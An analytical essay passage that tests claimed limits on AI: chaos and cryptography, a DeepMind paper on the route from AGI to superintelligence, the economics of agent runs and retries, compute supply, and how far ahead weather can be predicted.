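Chaos and cryptography, which Srinivasan counts among the reasons to think of AI as bounded, limit people too. No meteorologist can say whether it will rain in Lisbon on a given afternoon three months from now, and no cryptographer can read a well-encrypted message without the key. Since the standard for a general agent is a capable person, a system can fail at these tasks and still be one.

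The logic is sound, but it covers only the limits that people share, so each limit has to be checked separately. People keep learning from each day's work, for example, whereas today's models, as Genewein and colleagues describe them, stop changing once training ends. The argument about weather and ciphers doesn't apply to that limit.

People and machines can also share a limit but differ greatly in how well they cope with it. A ship's captain who can't forecast next month's storm can watch the sky and change course. A detective who can't break a cipher can look for the password on a slip of paper, or ask a judge to order the suspect to hand it over. They cope because they have senses, a body and legal standing. A system without these would be worse off than a person facing the same mathematics. A sceptic can therefore fall back from the claim that AI cannot predict chaos to the claim that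 AI cannot manage without predicting it. The second claim depends on what equipment and permissions AI systems have, so it might stop being true.

The argument is also purely defensive, because it removes a bad reason to call AI a tool without giving a good reason to call it anything else. A pocket calculator can't predict the weather three months ahead either, and nobody concludes from this that it is a general agent.

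Mathematical limits cannot separate tools from general agents. They do count against the idea of an all-powerful machine, which Srinivasan partly argues against in his essay, and Genewein and colleagues agree with him on that. They write that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments it can't simulate, work from imprecise measurements, and obey the speed of light and the theorems of logic. But they add that we can rarely tell from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

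### "From AGI to ASI"

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., June 2026, since revised) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that could outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem. The paper is mostly about what happens after AGI exists, so it bears only indirectly on whether today's systems will lead to AGI. But the forces it describes are already at work, and it discusses four routes by which they might advance AI further.

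Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment in it grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together, these multiply effective computing by 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to ten. It is uncertain how this computing turns into ability. More copies of a model would not make any one copy smarter, although a million fast copies might form a formidable organisation.

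**New methods.** The paper reports "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach is not enough for AGI. Extensions of current models might fix its weaknesses in learning, memory and planning, or a different design might be needed. The paper describes real paradigm changes as nearly impossible to forecast.

Groups of AI agents could divide up work as a company does and exchange information much faster than people can. No one knows whether near-identical copies would gain as much from teamwork as people with different skills do.

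**Recursive improvement.** AI can help build better AI through improved code and chips, data and tools that later systems reuse, and specialisation that frees resources for further growth.

People disagree sharply about this last route because different assumptions about growth lead to very different outcomes. Let x be the level of AI capability and k a constant. If progress is proportional to the level already reached, dx/dt = kx, growth is exponential. If better AI also raises the growth rate, for instance dx/dt = kx², then starting from x₀ the solution is x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which becomes infinite at the finite time 1/(kx₀). Nothing physical grows to infinity, because growth in finite systems eventually meets resistance and levels off, but nobody knows when this would happen to AI.

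There is some evidence that the loop has started. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities. METR studied Anthropic in October and found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several readings.

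Genewein and colleagues set seven possible frictions against these routes, each with something that might overcome it:

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good human text may run out this decade | Simulations, practice and models' own improved answers |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy may not keep up | Income from AI, greater efficiency, new infrastructure |
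| Method | Large neural networks may not suffice for AGI | Additions to the method, or a new one |
| Harder research | Researchers make the easy discoveries first | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts may not form new ones | Learning through interaction, or many systems together |
| Evaluation | Nobody has a fast, reliable way to score general ability above human level | AI that helps to build and run the tests |
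| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition may lead to restrictions | Commercial and international competition |

The authors think the growing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly. Keeping chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. With computing power for AI growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. However, this would speed up only the thinking, and experiments would still take time.

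Abstraction might be a more serious obstacle. Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern model could do if its vast training text contained only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation. If they are right, models may be excellent at combining human ideas and poor at originating them. So far this is only an intuition, because nobody has trained a large model of this kind on a comparable amount of text.

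Evaluation is the obstacle to self-improvement with the most direct evidence. A system that improves itself needs a way to tell which changes are improvements, and METR found that models could not yet design an evaluation worth using. If that weakness persists, self-improvement may work well on things that are easy to measure, such as the speed of code, and stall on things that are not.

The study also gives a theoretical reason to see today's systems as precursors. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent, considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates the weights as evidence comes in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but it combines a predictor with a planner, and recent theoretical work indicates that the predictor could provide most of the agent's capability. A language model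 is a predictor trained on an enormous range of text, and a scaffold adds a crude form of planning. On this view, today's systems already have rough versions of both parts of a general agent. The study leaves open whether scaffolds or further training can come anywhere near the planning that the theory requires.

Their boldest claim does not depend on general agents. If the cost of running a given AI workload keeps falling at least fourfold a year, work that only the most expensive systems can do now will become cheap and standard, much as machine-made cloth did. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization" and think some degree of it is highly plausible even if the best models stop improving. They are less sure how far it would go, because many tasks may still need people, who would then become the bottleneck, and the most useful systems may need so much more computing that they remain expensive.

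That description would fit a world full of cheap tools as well as a world of general agents, so the claim isn't evidence for either side. Genewein and colleagues also allow for the slow transformation that Narayanan expects, writing that AGI may itself turn out to be a "normal technology".

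## Whether the cost of each run caps what agents can do

Cost is the easiest of Srinivasan's four limits to check against spending records. Every model call costs money, but so does human labor, so cost rules out an agent only where it costs more than a person who could do the same job, or more than the job is worth. The useful figure is therefore the cost ratio, which is the cost of an AI's work on a task divided by the cost of a person's work on it. If cost capped what agents can do, this ratio would rise above one as jobs got longer.

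### How the bill for a long run adds up

Long runs cost more than short ones because they have more steps and because each call repeats the earlier text. If each of n turns adds k tokens, the total the model reads is

k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2

An agent that runs for 100 turns and adds 1,000 tokens each turn reads 5.05 million tokens in total, of which only 100,000 are new. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, the run costs about $15.

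Providers charge around a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already processed, according to Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) in *The Price of Progress*. With this discount, the new tokens cost $0.30 and the reread ones about $1.49, so the run costs under $2. The cost still grows with the square of the number of turns. A run of 1,000 turns would cost about $153, or 86 times as much for ten times the turns. A scaffold can avoid most of this growth by condensing the record. If it started again from a short summary every 100 turns, the 1,000 turns would cost about $18 plus a little for the summaries. The steep growth therefore comes from a design that engineers can change, though an agent working from a summary may lack some detail it needs.

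Actual bills also include the model's output, which costs more per token than its input. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to the cloud-services company DoiT.

Kristensen and Klicius (2026), in *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*, point out from their work on GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, that shorter outputs can cost more. The same arithmetic helps to explain why. In the example above, the hundredth turn rereads nearly 100,000 tokens, which even at the discount costs as much as 10,000 new ones. Cost therefore has to be counted over the whole task, because trimming a few hundred tokens from the text an agent receives costs more than it saves if the agent then needs another turn to find what is missing.

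The cost of a run is also hard to predict. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes research in which the cost of running the same agent on the same task varied by up to 30 times. The amount of text an agent will accumulate can't be known in advance, and the models' estimates of their own costs were consistently too low. A task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its cost. A firm can cap spending on each run, but a cap close to the typical cost will cut off some runs that would have succeeded.

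### Cheaper performance, dearer records

The price of a given level of performance is falling fast, while the cost of the best performance available is rising. Gundlach and colleagues measured both. They took past token prices from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark, which gave them the cost of running the whole test. Their three benchmarks cover hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (a mock version of the AIME contest) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

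log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time in years and the logit function stretches a score between zero and one over the whole number line. The coefficient β₂ describes how the price changes over time at a fixed score, and e^(−β₂) is the factor by which it falls each year.

Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year in science, 11.7 in mathematics and 4.7 in software. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 for science, 5.3 to 25.9 for mathematics and 0.7 to 32 for software. A factor below one would mean that prices rose, so the software data don't establish that prices fell. This uncertainty is a problem because most of the evidence on time horizons comes from software.

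Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They took the trend for these models alone, adjusted for falling hardware prices, and attributed the remaining factor of about three a year to better algorithms.

Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI found a faster fall in 2026. According to Genewein and colleagues, they also tracked the price of reaching fixed benchmark scores, which had dropped 13-fold a year since 2023, averaged over reasoning, mathematics and science. The earlier starting date may explain part of the difference, because prices may have fallen unusually quickly when the technology was new. An older Epoch AI estimate ranged from nine to 900 times a year, depending on the level of performance. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats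 that estimate as less than ideal evidence, because it did not account for how much text reasoning models write, and puts the fall very roughly at five to ten times a year. In its main example, one OpenAI model used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and a later one used 5 million in December. The later model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

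The list price of a token falls more slowly than the price of a given level of performance, because this year's cheap models can do what last year's expensive ones did. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices for the cheapest class of models halve every 1.1 years, a fall of only 1.9 times a year, and that prices for flagship models show almost no steady decline.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate, however, that the cost of running the best-scoring model grew by a factor of three to 18 each year, as leading models became larger and reasoned at greater length. This range comes from only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. In science, scores improved only about half as fast at a fixed cost, so about half the measured progress accompanied higher spending. In software and mathematics, record scores improved just 12% and 14% faster, respectively, than cost-adjusted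 scores. Higher spending therefore explains little of the progress in software, where agents are strongest.

A new ability would then tend to start out expensive and become cheap within a few years. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 two years later, so cost would delay such uses but not prevent them. But Epoch AI says the fall might slow, because models below some size may be too small to be good general agents, however well a company trains them. Small models trained to imitate large ones also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in price may exaggerate the fall for real work.

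Epoch AI wrote its essay in reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects the cost of each run to remain a burden. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps models mostly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but each customer has to pay for each long output. Epoch AI largely agrees with Ord about where the gains come from but disputes how long the expense will last. It also considers the public data on reinforcement learning too limited to show how much further training can help.

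### Ord's hourly cost and a reply

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord raised the problem that the trend in time horizons is based on the best performance METR can get from a model, more or less regardless of cost. If costs rise faster than horizons, the trend shows what is possible but not what anybody would pay for, which Ord compares to Formula 1 racing. He therefore looked at an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of a task as long as the model's time horizon, divided by that horizon in hours of human work.

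His data came from a METR chart that shows how several models' time horizons grow as the permitted spending per task increases. Both axes are logarithmic, so every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of one. The line for people is nearly straight because an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. It corresponds to $120 an hour at best. Each model's curve rises steeply and then flattens.

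Ord marked two points on each curve. The first is the sweet spot, where the curve just touches a line of constant hourly cost and the model costs least per hour. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. The second is the saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so a 10% rise in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that the choice of a tenth is arbitrary.

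At their sweet spots, the agents' hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Near their limits, they cost far more. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour where its curve flattened. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120, the same as a person, on two-hour tasks. On tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and would still fail half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would increasingly lag behind METR's trend.

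Ord acknowledged that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of the older and expensive o1, so their true costs might be several times lower. He also acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date, which a claim about change over time requires.

A critic replied in 2026, using METR's published records of individual runs. For each model, the critic took the tasks it had completed that were 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as its time horizon, estimated the cost of the tokens, and divided that by the human cost implied by METR's figures. The median ratio was about 3% for current frontier models, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The critic also calculated how long a task each model could complete within a fixed fraction of the human cost. Even when that fraction was 1/32, this length doubled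 about every three months, much like the time horizon without a budget.

The two analyses differ sharply mainly because Ord used spending limits and the critic used actual spending. Suppose a model completes most one-hour tasks for $1 each and a few four-hour tasks for $20 each, and has a horizon of 1.6 hours. If METR lowers the limit from $20 to $5 per task, the four-hour successes become failures, the fitted curve shifts, and the horizon falls. The model therefore needs a $20 limit to reach its full horizon, and dividing $20 by 1.6 hours gives $12.50 an hour, even though a typical one-hour success costs $1. The real figures follow this pattern. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method needs a limit of more than $10 to produce a horizon in that range. By the critic's calculation, the method overstates hourly costs by a factor of between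 nine and 64, depending on the model, and an error that varies this much could easily create or hide a trend.

Differences in coverage matter too. The critic had more models, newer ones, and better price data for OpenAI's, but the critic's main figure leaves out failed attempts, which customers also pay for. If half the attempts fail and each costs as much as a success, the ratio is 6% instead of 3%. In a version that included failures, costs rose noticeably for o1 and o3 but hardly changed for most other models. The critic also had to assume an even split between tokens read and written, and METR's scaffolds differed between models. None of these problems looks large enough to turn 3% into 100%. The critic has the better method for estimating what an ordinary job near the horizon costs, but Ord's curves still show that pushing a model to the edge of its ability gets very expensive.

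### What extra spending buys

Newer data from METR concerns open-ended work, where spending more can always bring further gains. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on budgets below that point and less on budgets above it.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% gain takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then let six models work on the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days.

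The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured them again. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, giving them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. METR estimates all the human work on the contest at roughly $250,000. The contest's maintainer admired one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data, but described most of the agents' changes as fiddling with settings and would have rejected some as too brittle.

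Tokens were a small part of these bills. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, because each agent had 32 high-end chips and probably used them wastefully. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. For work of this kind, a cost ratio based on tokens alone would leave out most of the expense.

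METR found that cheaper experiments would barely change the largest speed-up the agents reached. In its account, the agents find the improvements they are capable of within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and running them again mostly turns up the same ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's research agents similarly failed with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The dollar figures depend heavily on what a 1% gain is assumed to cost a person. If it costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon drops from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that METR did not test the newest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also did not measure people working with agents, which is how most researchers use them.

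### When it pays to try again

If an agent is cheap but unreliable, an employer can run it repeatedly until it succeeds. How well this works depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Ord suggested in 2025 that agents have something like a half-life, so that an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance at two hours and about 6% at four. In *Agent Economics* (2026), Stakenborg combined this idea with the price of model calls.

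Let h be the half-life, which is also the time horizon, and t the length of a task in human hours. The agent then succeeds with probability 2^(−t/h). If attempts are independent, the average number needed is one divided by that probability, or 2^(t/h). Let an attempt cost c dollars for each hour of task length. The average cost of a success is

c · t · 2^(t/h)

A person paid w dollars an hour costs w · t. The two are equal when 2^(t/h) = w/c, which gives a break-even length of

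t = h · log₂(w/c)

With a cost ratio of 3%, w/c is about 33 and log₂(w/c) is about 5, so retrying is worth the cost for tasks up to roughly five times as long as the time horizon.

| Task length | Chance of success | Average attempts | Cost compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 50% | 2 | 6% |
| 2h | 25% | 4 | 12% |
| 3h | 13% | 8 | 24% |
| 4h | 6% | 16 | 48% |
| 5h | 3% | 32 | 96% |
| 6h | 1.6% | 64 | 192% |

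Halving the agent's price adds only one h to the break-even length, because it adds one to the logarithm, whereas doubling h doubles the length. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a limit of about ten hours, which would rise to 12 at half the price and to 20 with twice the horizon. An eightfold fall in price, about what a year now brings, adds three h to the limit. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons double every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year and would raise the limit tenfold. Stakenborg concludes that lower prices alone can hardly move the limit, and that the half-life is the only number that matters much.

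That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that success keeps halving. METR's logistic curve falls more slowly for long tasks. With its slope parameter β at one, the chance of success is 1/(1 + t/h), which at five times the horizon is 17% instead of 3%. The average cost of a success becomes c · t · (1 + t/h), and the break-even length is h · (w/c − 1), or about 32 times the horizon. Halving the price would then roughly double the break-even length, so price would matter as much as reliability.

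The measured curves lie closer to the logistic version. If success halved with every h hours, the horizon for 80% success would be about three times shorter than the one for 50%, but Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter. This evidence comes from tasks where success is fairly common, however. Far beyond the horizon, successes are so rare that the curves are hard to tell apart, and the break-even length depends on the success rate there.

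The formula's other doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent, which makes it overestimate agents. Retrying doesn't help with tasks that an agent always fails, and in METR's tests GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it always succeeds on another third, has an even chance on each attempt at the rest, and gets up to four attempts at each task, it will complete about 65% of the tasks, using an average of 3.5 attempts per success. At 3% of a person's cost per attempt, each completed task costs about 11% of what a person would. That is still much cheaper, but more than a third of the tasks remain undone, and the agent would fail nearly all of those however many more attempts the employer paid for.

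The formula also assumes that every attempt starts from scratch. If a job of length 5h can be divided into five parts, each testable before the next begins, the average cost falls from 96% of a person's to 6%. METR defines its tasks as units that can't easily be split this way, but many real projects can be. Cost per attempt may also grow faster than task length if the scaffold lets the run's record accumulate. The one good result must also be picked out from 31 failures, which can cost more than the tokens when only a person can do it.

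### Some bills from 2026

In 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in the programming language Rust. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes a project of about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review, during which GitHub kept releasing new versions. Jovanović (2026) noted in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, an article on the hype around the project, that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens.

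The engineer, who had a team supporting him, estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Five engineers working for one year at $120 an hour would cost $1.2 million, so on that assumption the token bill was about a tenth of the human cost. Adding one engineer's time for 14.5 weeks at the same rate, about $70,000, raises the ratio to 16%, before counting the colleagues who reviewed the code. GitHub might never have paid for the human version. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

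On well-defined problems the ratio can be far lower. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. If the expert's time costs $120 an hour, $3 is about 0.3% of the cost of an eight-hour day and 2.5% of the cost of one hour. Retries would add little to the model's cost, since it was right almost every time.

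Prices have been much higher at the limit of what models can do. Gundlach and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in 2024 to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. That is too much to pay an agent to solve puzzles, but the run showed that a model could solve them.

Somebody chose to publicise each of these cases, and projects that used up their budgets and failed are less likely to be reported. Still, the published cases show that using an agent for a job worth a large team's time can be easily affordable when tests can catch most of the agent's mistakes.

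### Chips and power

Even if each run costs little, the available computing power limits how many can happen at once. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The capacity to run agents has grown faster, at 4.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal when a model rereads long histories.

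In some places, demand is growing even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. If that continued for a year, the value would grow about 4,000-fold. No supply of chips could match that, so either the growth will slow or other users will go without chips. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, describes demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply.

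Scarcity lets sellers keep prices above their costs, so customers may not receive all the savings from better chips and algorithms. It also limits how many people can use the most demanding models. Suppose the computing needed for record performance rises as fast as its cost, by three to 18 times a year, while capacity rises 4.6 times. Each year the world could run about one and a half times as many record-level jobs as the year before at the lower rate, but only a quarter as many at the higher rate. The best agents might then go to a few rich firms while slightly older ones became cheap for everyone else.

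Electricity is a small part of the cost of a run. METR's speedrun bills work out at very roughly $2 an hour for each Nvidia H100 chip. Such a chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, which at an illustrative ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs seven cents an hour before cooling. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the cost of a run by only a few per cent. The supply of electricity matters more than its price, because a data centre that can't get enough power can't run its chips, however much its owner would pay.

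These supply limits restrict how many agents can run at once and can slow the spread of AI for years, but they don't cap the length of any one job. If running costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if investment in chips stopped growing. They caution that in contests such as cyber-defence, both sides would respond to lower prices by running more agents.

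### What data would settle the matter

METR could resolve most of the dispute between Ord and his critic by running every model with the same scaffold and publishing the full cost of each run, including failures and experiments. The data would show whether the cost ratio at each model's horizon rises towards one with later release dates, as Ord fears, or stays at a few per cent. The critic's analysis predates the models with 27-hour horizons. If the ratio for those models is still near 3%, token prices are not limiting agents.

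Testing the retry model would require a different experiment, in which one agent attempts each of a set of tasks many times, perhaps a hundred. The tasks would be between two and 20 times as long as the agent's horizon. The results would show whether the success rate keeps halving as tasks get longer or falls more slowly, and what share of the tasks the agent never completes. If that share is large, the constraint is ability, and spending more on retries would help little. If it is small and the success rate falls slowly, every drop in price would extend the range of jobs worth giving to an agent.

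Firms hold the third set of data. They would need to record the full cost of each project, including the wages of everyone who wrote instructions, reviewed results and cleaned up afterwards, and to count the projects they abandoned. A sample of a few hundred projects, chosen before anyone knew their outcomes, would be better evidence than headlines about a single rewrite.

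## Whether chaos sets a ceiling on prediction and control

A bigger budget lets agents take on many more jobs, but it barely extends how far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system. In such a system, like the weather, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, even though everything follows fixed rules. Srinivasan is largely right that chaos limits prediction, but whether it also limits what an agent can achieve depends on how often the agent can observe the system and intervene.

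### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster measures the state of a chaotic system with a small error d₀, and errors grow at a steady rate L. After time t the error is

d(t) = d₀ · e^(Lt)

The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some size D that the forecaster can't tolerate. Setting d(t) equal to D and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/L) · ln(D/d₀)

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives essentially this formula for any agent that works by computation. The formula has no term for the agent's intelligence. A more intelligent agent may build better instruments and so reduce d₀, but L is a property of the system. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of d₀, even large gains in precision extend the forecast only slightly. A forecaster whose measurement error is a thousandth of the tolerated error must reduce it to a millionth to predict twice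 as far ahead, and to a billionth to predict three times as far. The formula also assumes a perfect model of the system, so real forecasts do worse.

Jeffrey Heninger (2023) worked out a simple example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A ball bounces between three round discs on a frictionless pinball table, and the player wants to know where it will go. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps g between the discs are 5 cm.

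Take two almost identical shots on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. They strike the disc at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces in slightly different directions. The two directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. A bounce doubles that difference, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R, and after crossing the gap they are at least 2gd/R apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least

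2g/R = (2 × 5)/2 = 5

Twelve bounces multiply an initial error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody could predict whether the ball will hit the next one. With an initial error of a tenth of a millimetre, the forecaster loses track after about three bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about four bounces, because ln 1,000 divided by ln 5 is 4.3.

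Heninger cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in calling an atom's width the finest precision possible, but that limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle would allow a starting error of only about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a ten-millionth of an atom's width, although the vibrating atoms on the surfaces of the ball and discs would swamp such precision. Even with that precision, the ball would become unpredictable after about 22 bounces, less than twice as many as with a starting error of an atom's width.

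In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a system with unlimited cognitive ability, memory and computing power, but still subject to the laws of physics, could not reliably make most predictions about the future of a chaotic system. They conclude that any skill that depends on such predictions has a low ceiling. They don't claim that intelligence is useless in chaotic systems, and they acknowledge that it is hard to prove how unpredictable the messy systems people care about most are.

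Machine learning does well within this ceiling. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 simple chaotic systems, and the best made accurate predictions for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. In one Lyapunov time, 1/L, an error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Over 24 Lyapunov times, it grows by a factor of about 26 billion, so the starting values must be accurate to ten or eleven digits, which a computer simulation can provide but a weather balloon can't.

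### How far ahead weather forecasts can reach

The atmosphere may be even less predictable than the formula suggests. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made in 1969. Errors in the position of a large storm system double about every three days, errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside clouds faster still. Each time forecasters measure and model finer details, they therefore gain less time than before. In Palmer's illustration, a model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of its grid cells adds three and a half days, halving it again adds one and three quarters, and so on:

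7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days

The logarithmic formula implies that enough precision could extend a forecast to any length, but in Lorenz's picture no improvement short of perfection could extend it beyond two weeks. When Palmer was writing, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion behave as Lorenz described, so the two-week limit is a conjecture. It does follow from chaos itself that even large gains in precision lengthen a forecast only a little.

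Computer experiments give roughly the same limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025) review several in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. In one, cutting measurement errors to a tenth of today's level extended useful forecasts to about 15 days outside the tropics and polar regions. In others, useful forecasts reached 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed weather records instead of solving the equations of physics. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have outperformed the best physics-based models for up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Their success suggests that chaos can set a real limit on prediction that is still much higher than people think. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh,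 Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from data alone would require 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was based on searching the records for a day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns of change.

AI models have so far improved some predictions beyond two weeks, but they have not extended daily weather forecasts much further. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) note in *S2S-JEPA* that AI forecasts deteriorate at that range, largely because developers train the models to reproduce fine details that are no longer predictable. Their model forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It roughly matches the leading European physics-based system and beats it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) also distinguishes fast from slow components, and argues that no model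 design can give skilful forecasts of individual weather systems once the initial errors have grown as large as the weather's normal variation. A farmer can learn that next month will probably be dry, but not whether it will rain on the day of the harvest.

### What AI models reveal about the limit

If AI weather models behaved like the atmosphere, researchers could use them to measure how far ahead it can be predicted. Palmer describes a test by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who took a typical error in the starting conditions and divided it by 1,000. The reduced error grew very fast at first in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument requires, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather. Chen and colleagues tested four newer AI models, which produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. Errors spread from small scales to large ones as expected, but the models still reproduced the rapid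 early growth of the smallest errors poorly. Their test covered only five days from one starting date in June 2021.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that small errors fail to grow explosively in AI weather models because the training data leave out small and fast processes. They used a simplified atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast those variables well, but small errors did not grow explosively. In models trained on every variable at every step, small errors did grow this way, but the forecasts were about seven times worse. The official versions of Pangu-Weather follow the same pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward one hour at a time gives them for only two days.

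Leaving out the details seems to help because a model can learn their average effect on large weather systems without taking on their errors. But it also makes the model a poor way to estimate how far ahead weather can be predicted. Errors in such a model double about once a day, so cutting the initial error to a thousandth would seem to extend the forecast by ten days. If Lorenz was right, the gain in the real atmosphere would be much smaller.

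Vonich and Hakim recently challenged the two-week limit on weather forecasting. They ran GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, from recorded weather conditions and compared its forecast with what had happened. They then calculated how to adjust the starting conditions to shrink the error, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments always reduced the ten-day error, by 86% on average. In a smaller set that they optimised over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. On the strict view of the two-week limit, no starting conditions should produce useful forecasts that far ahead.

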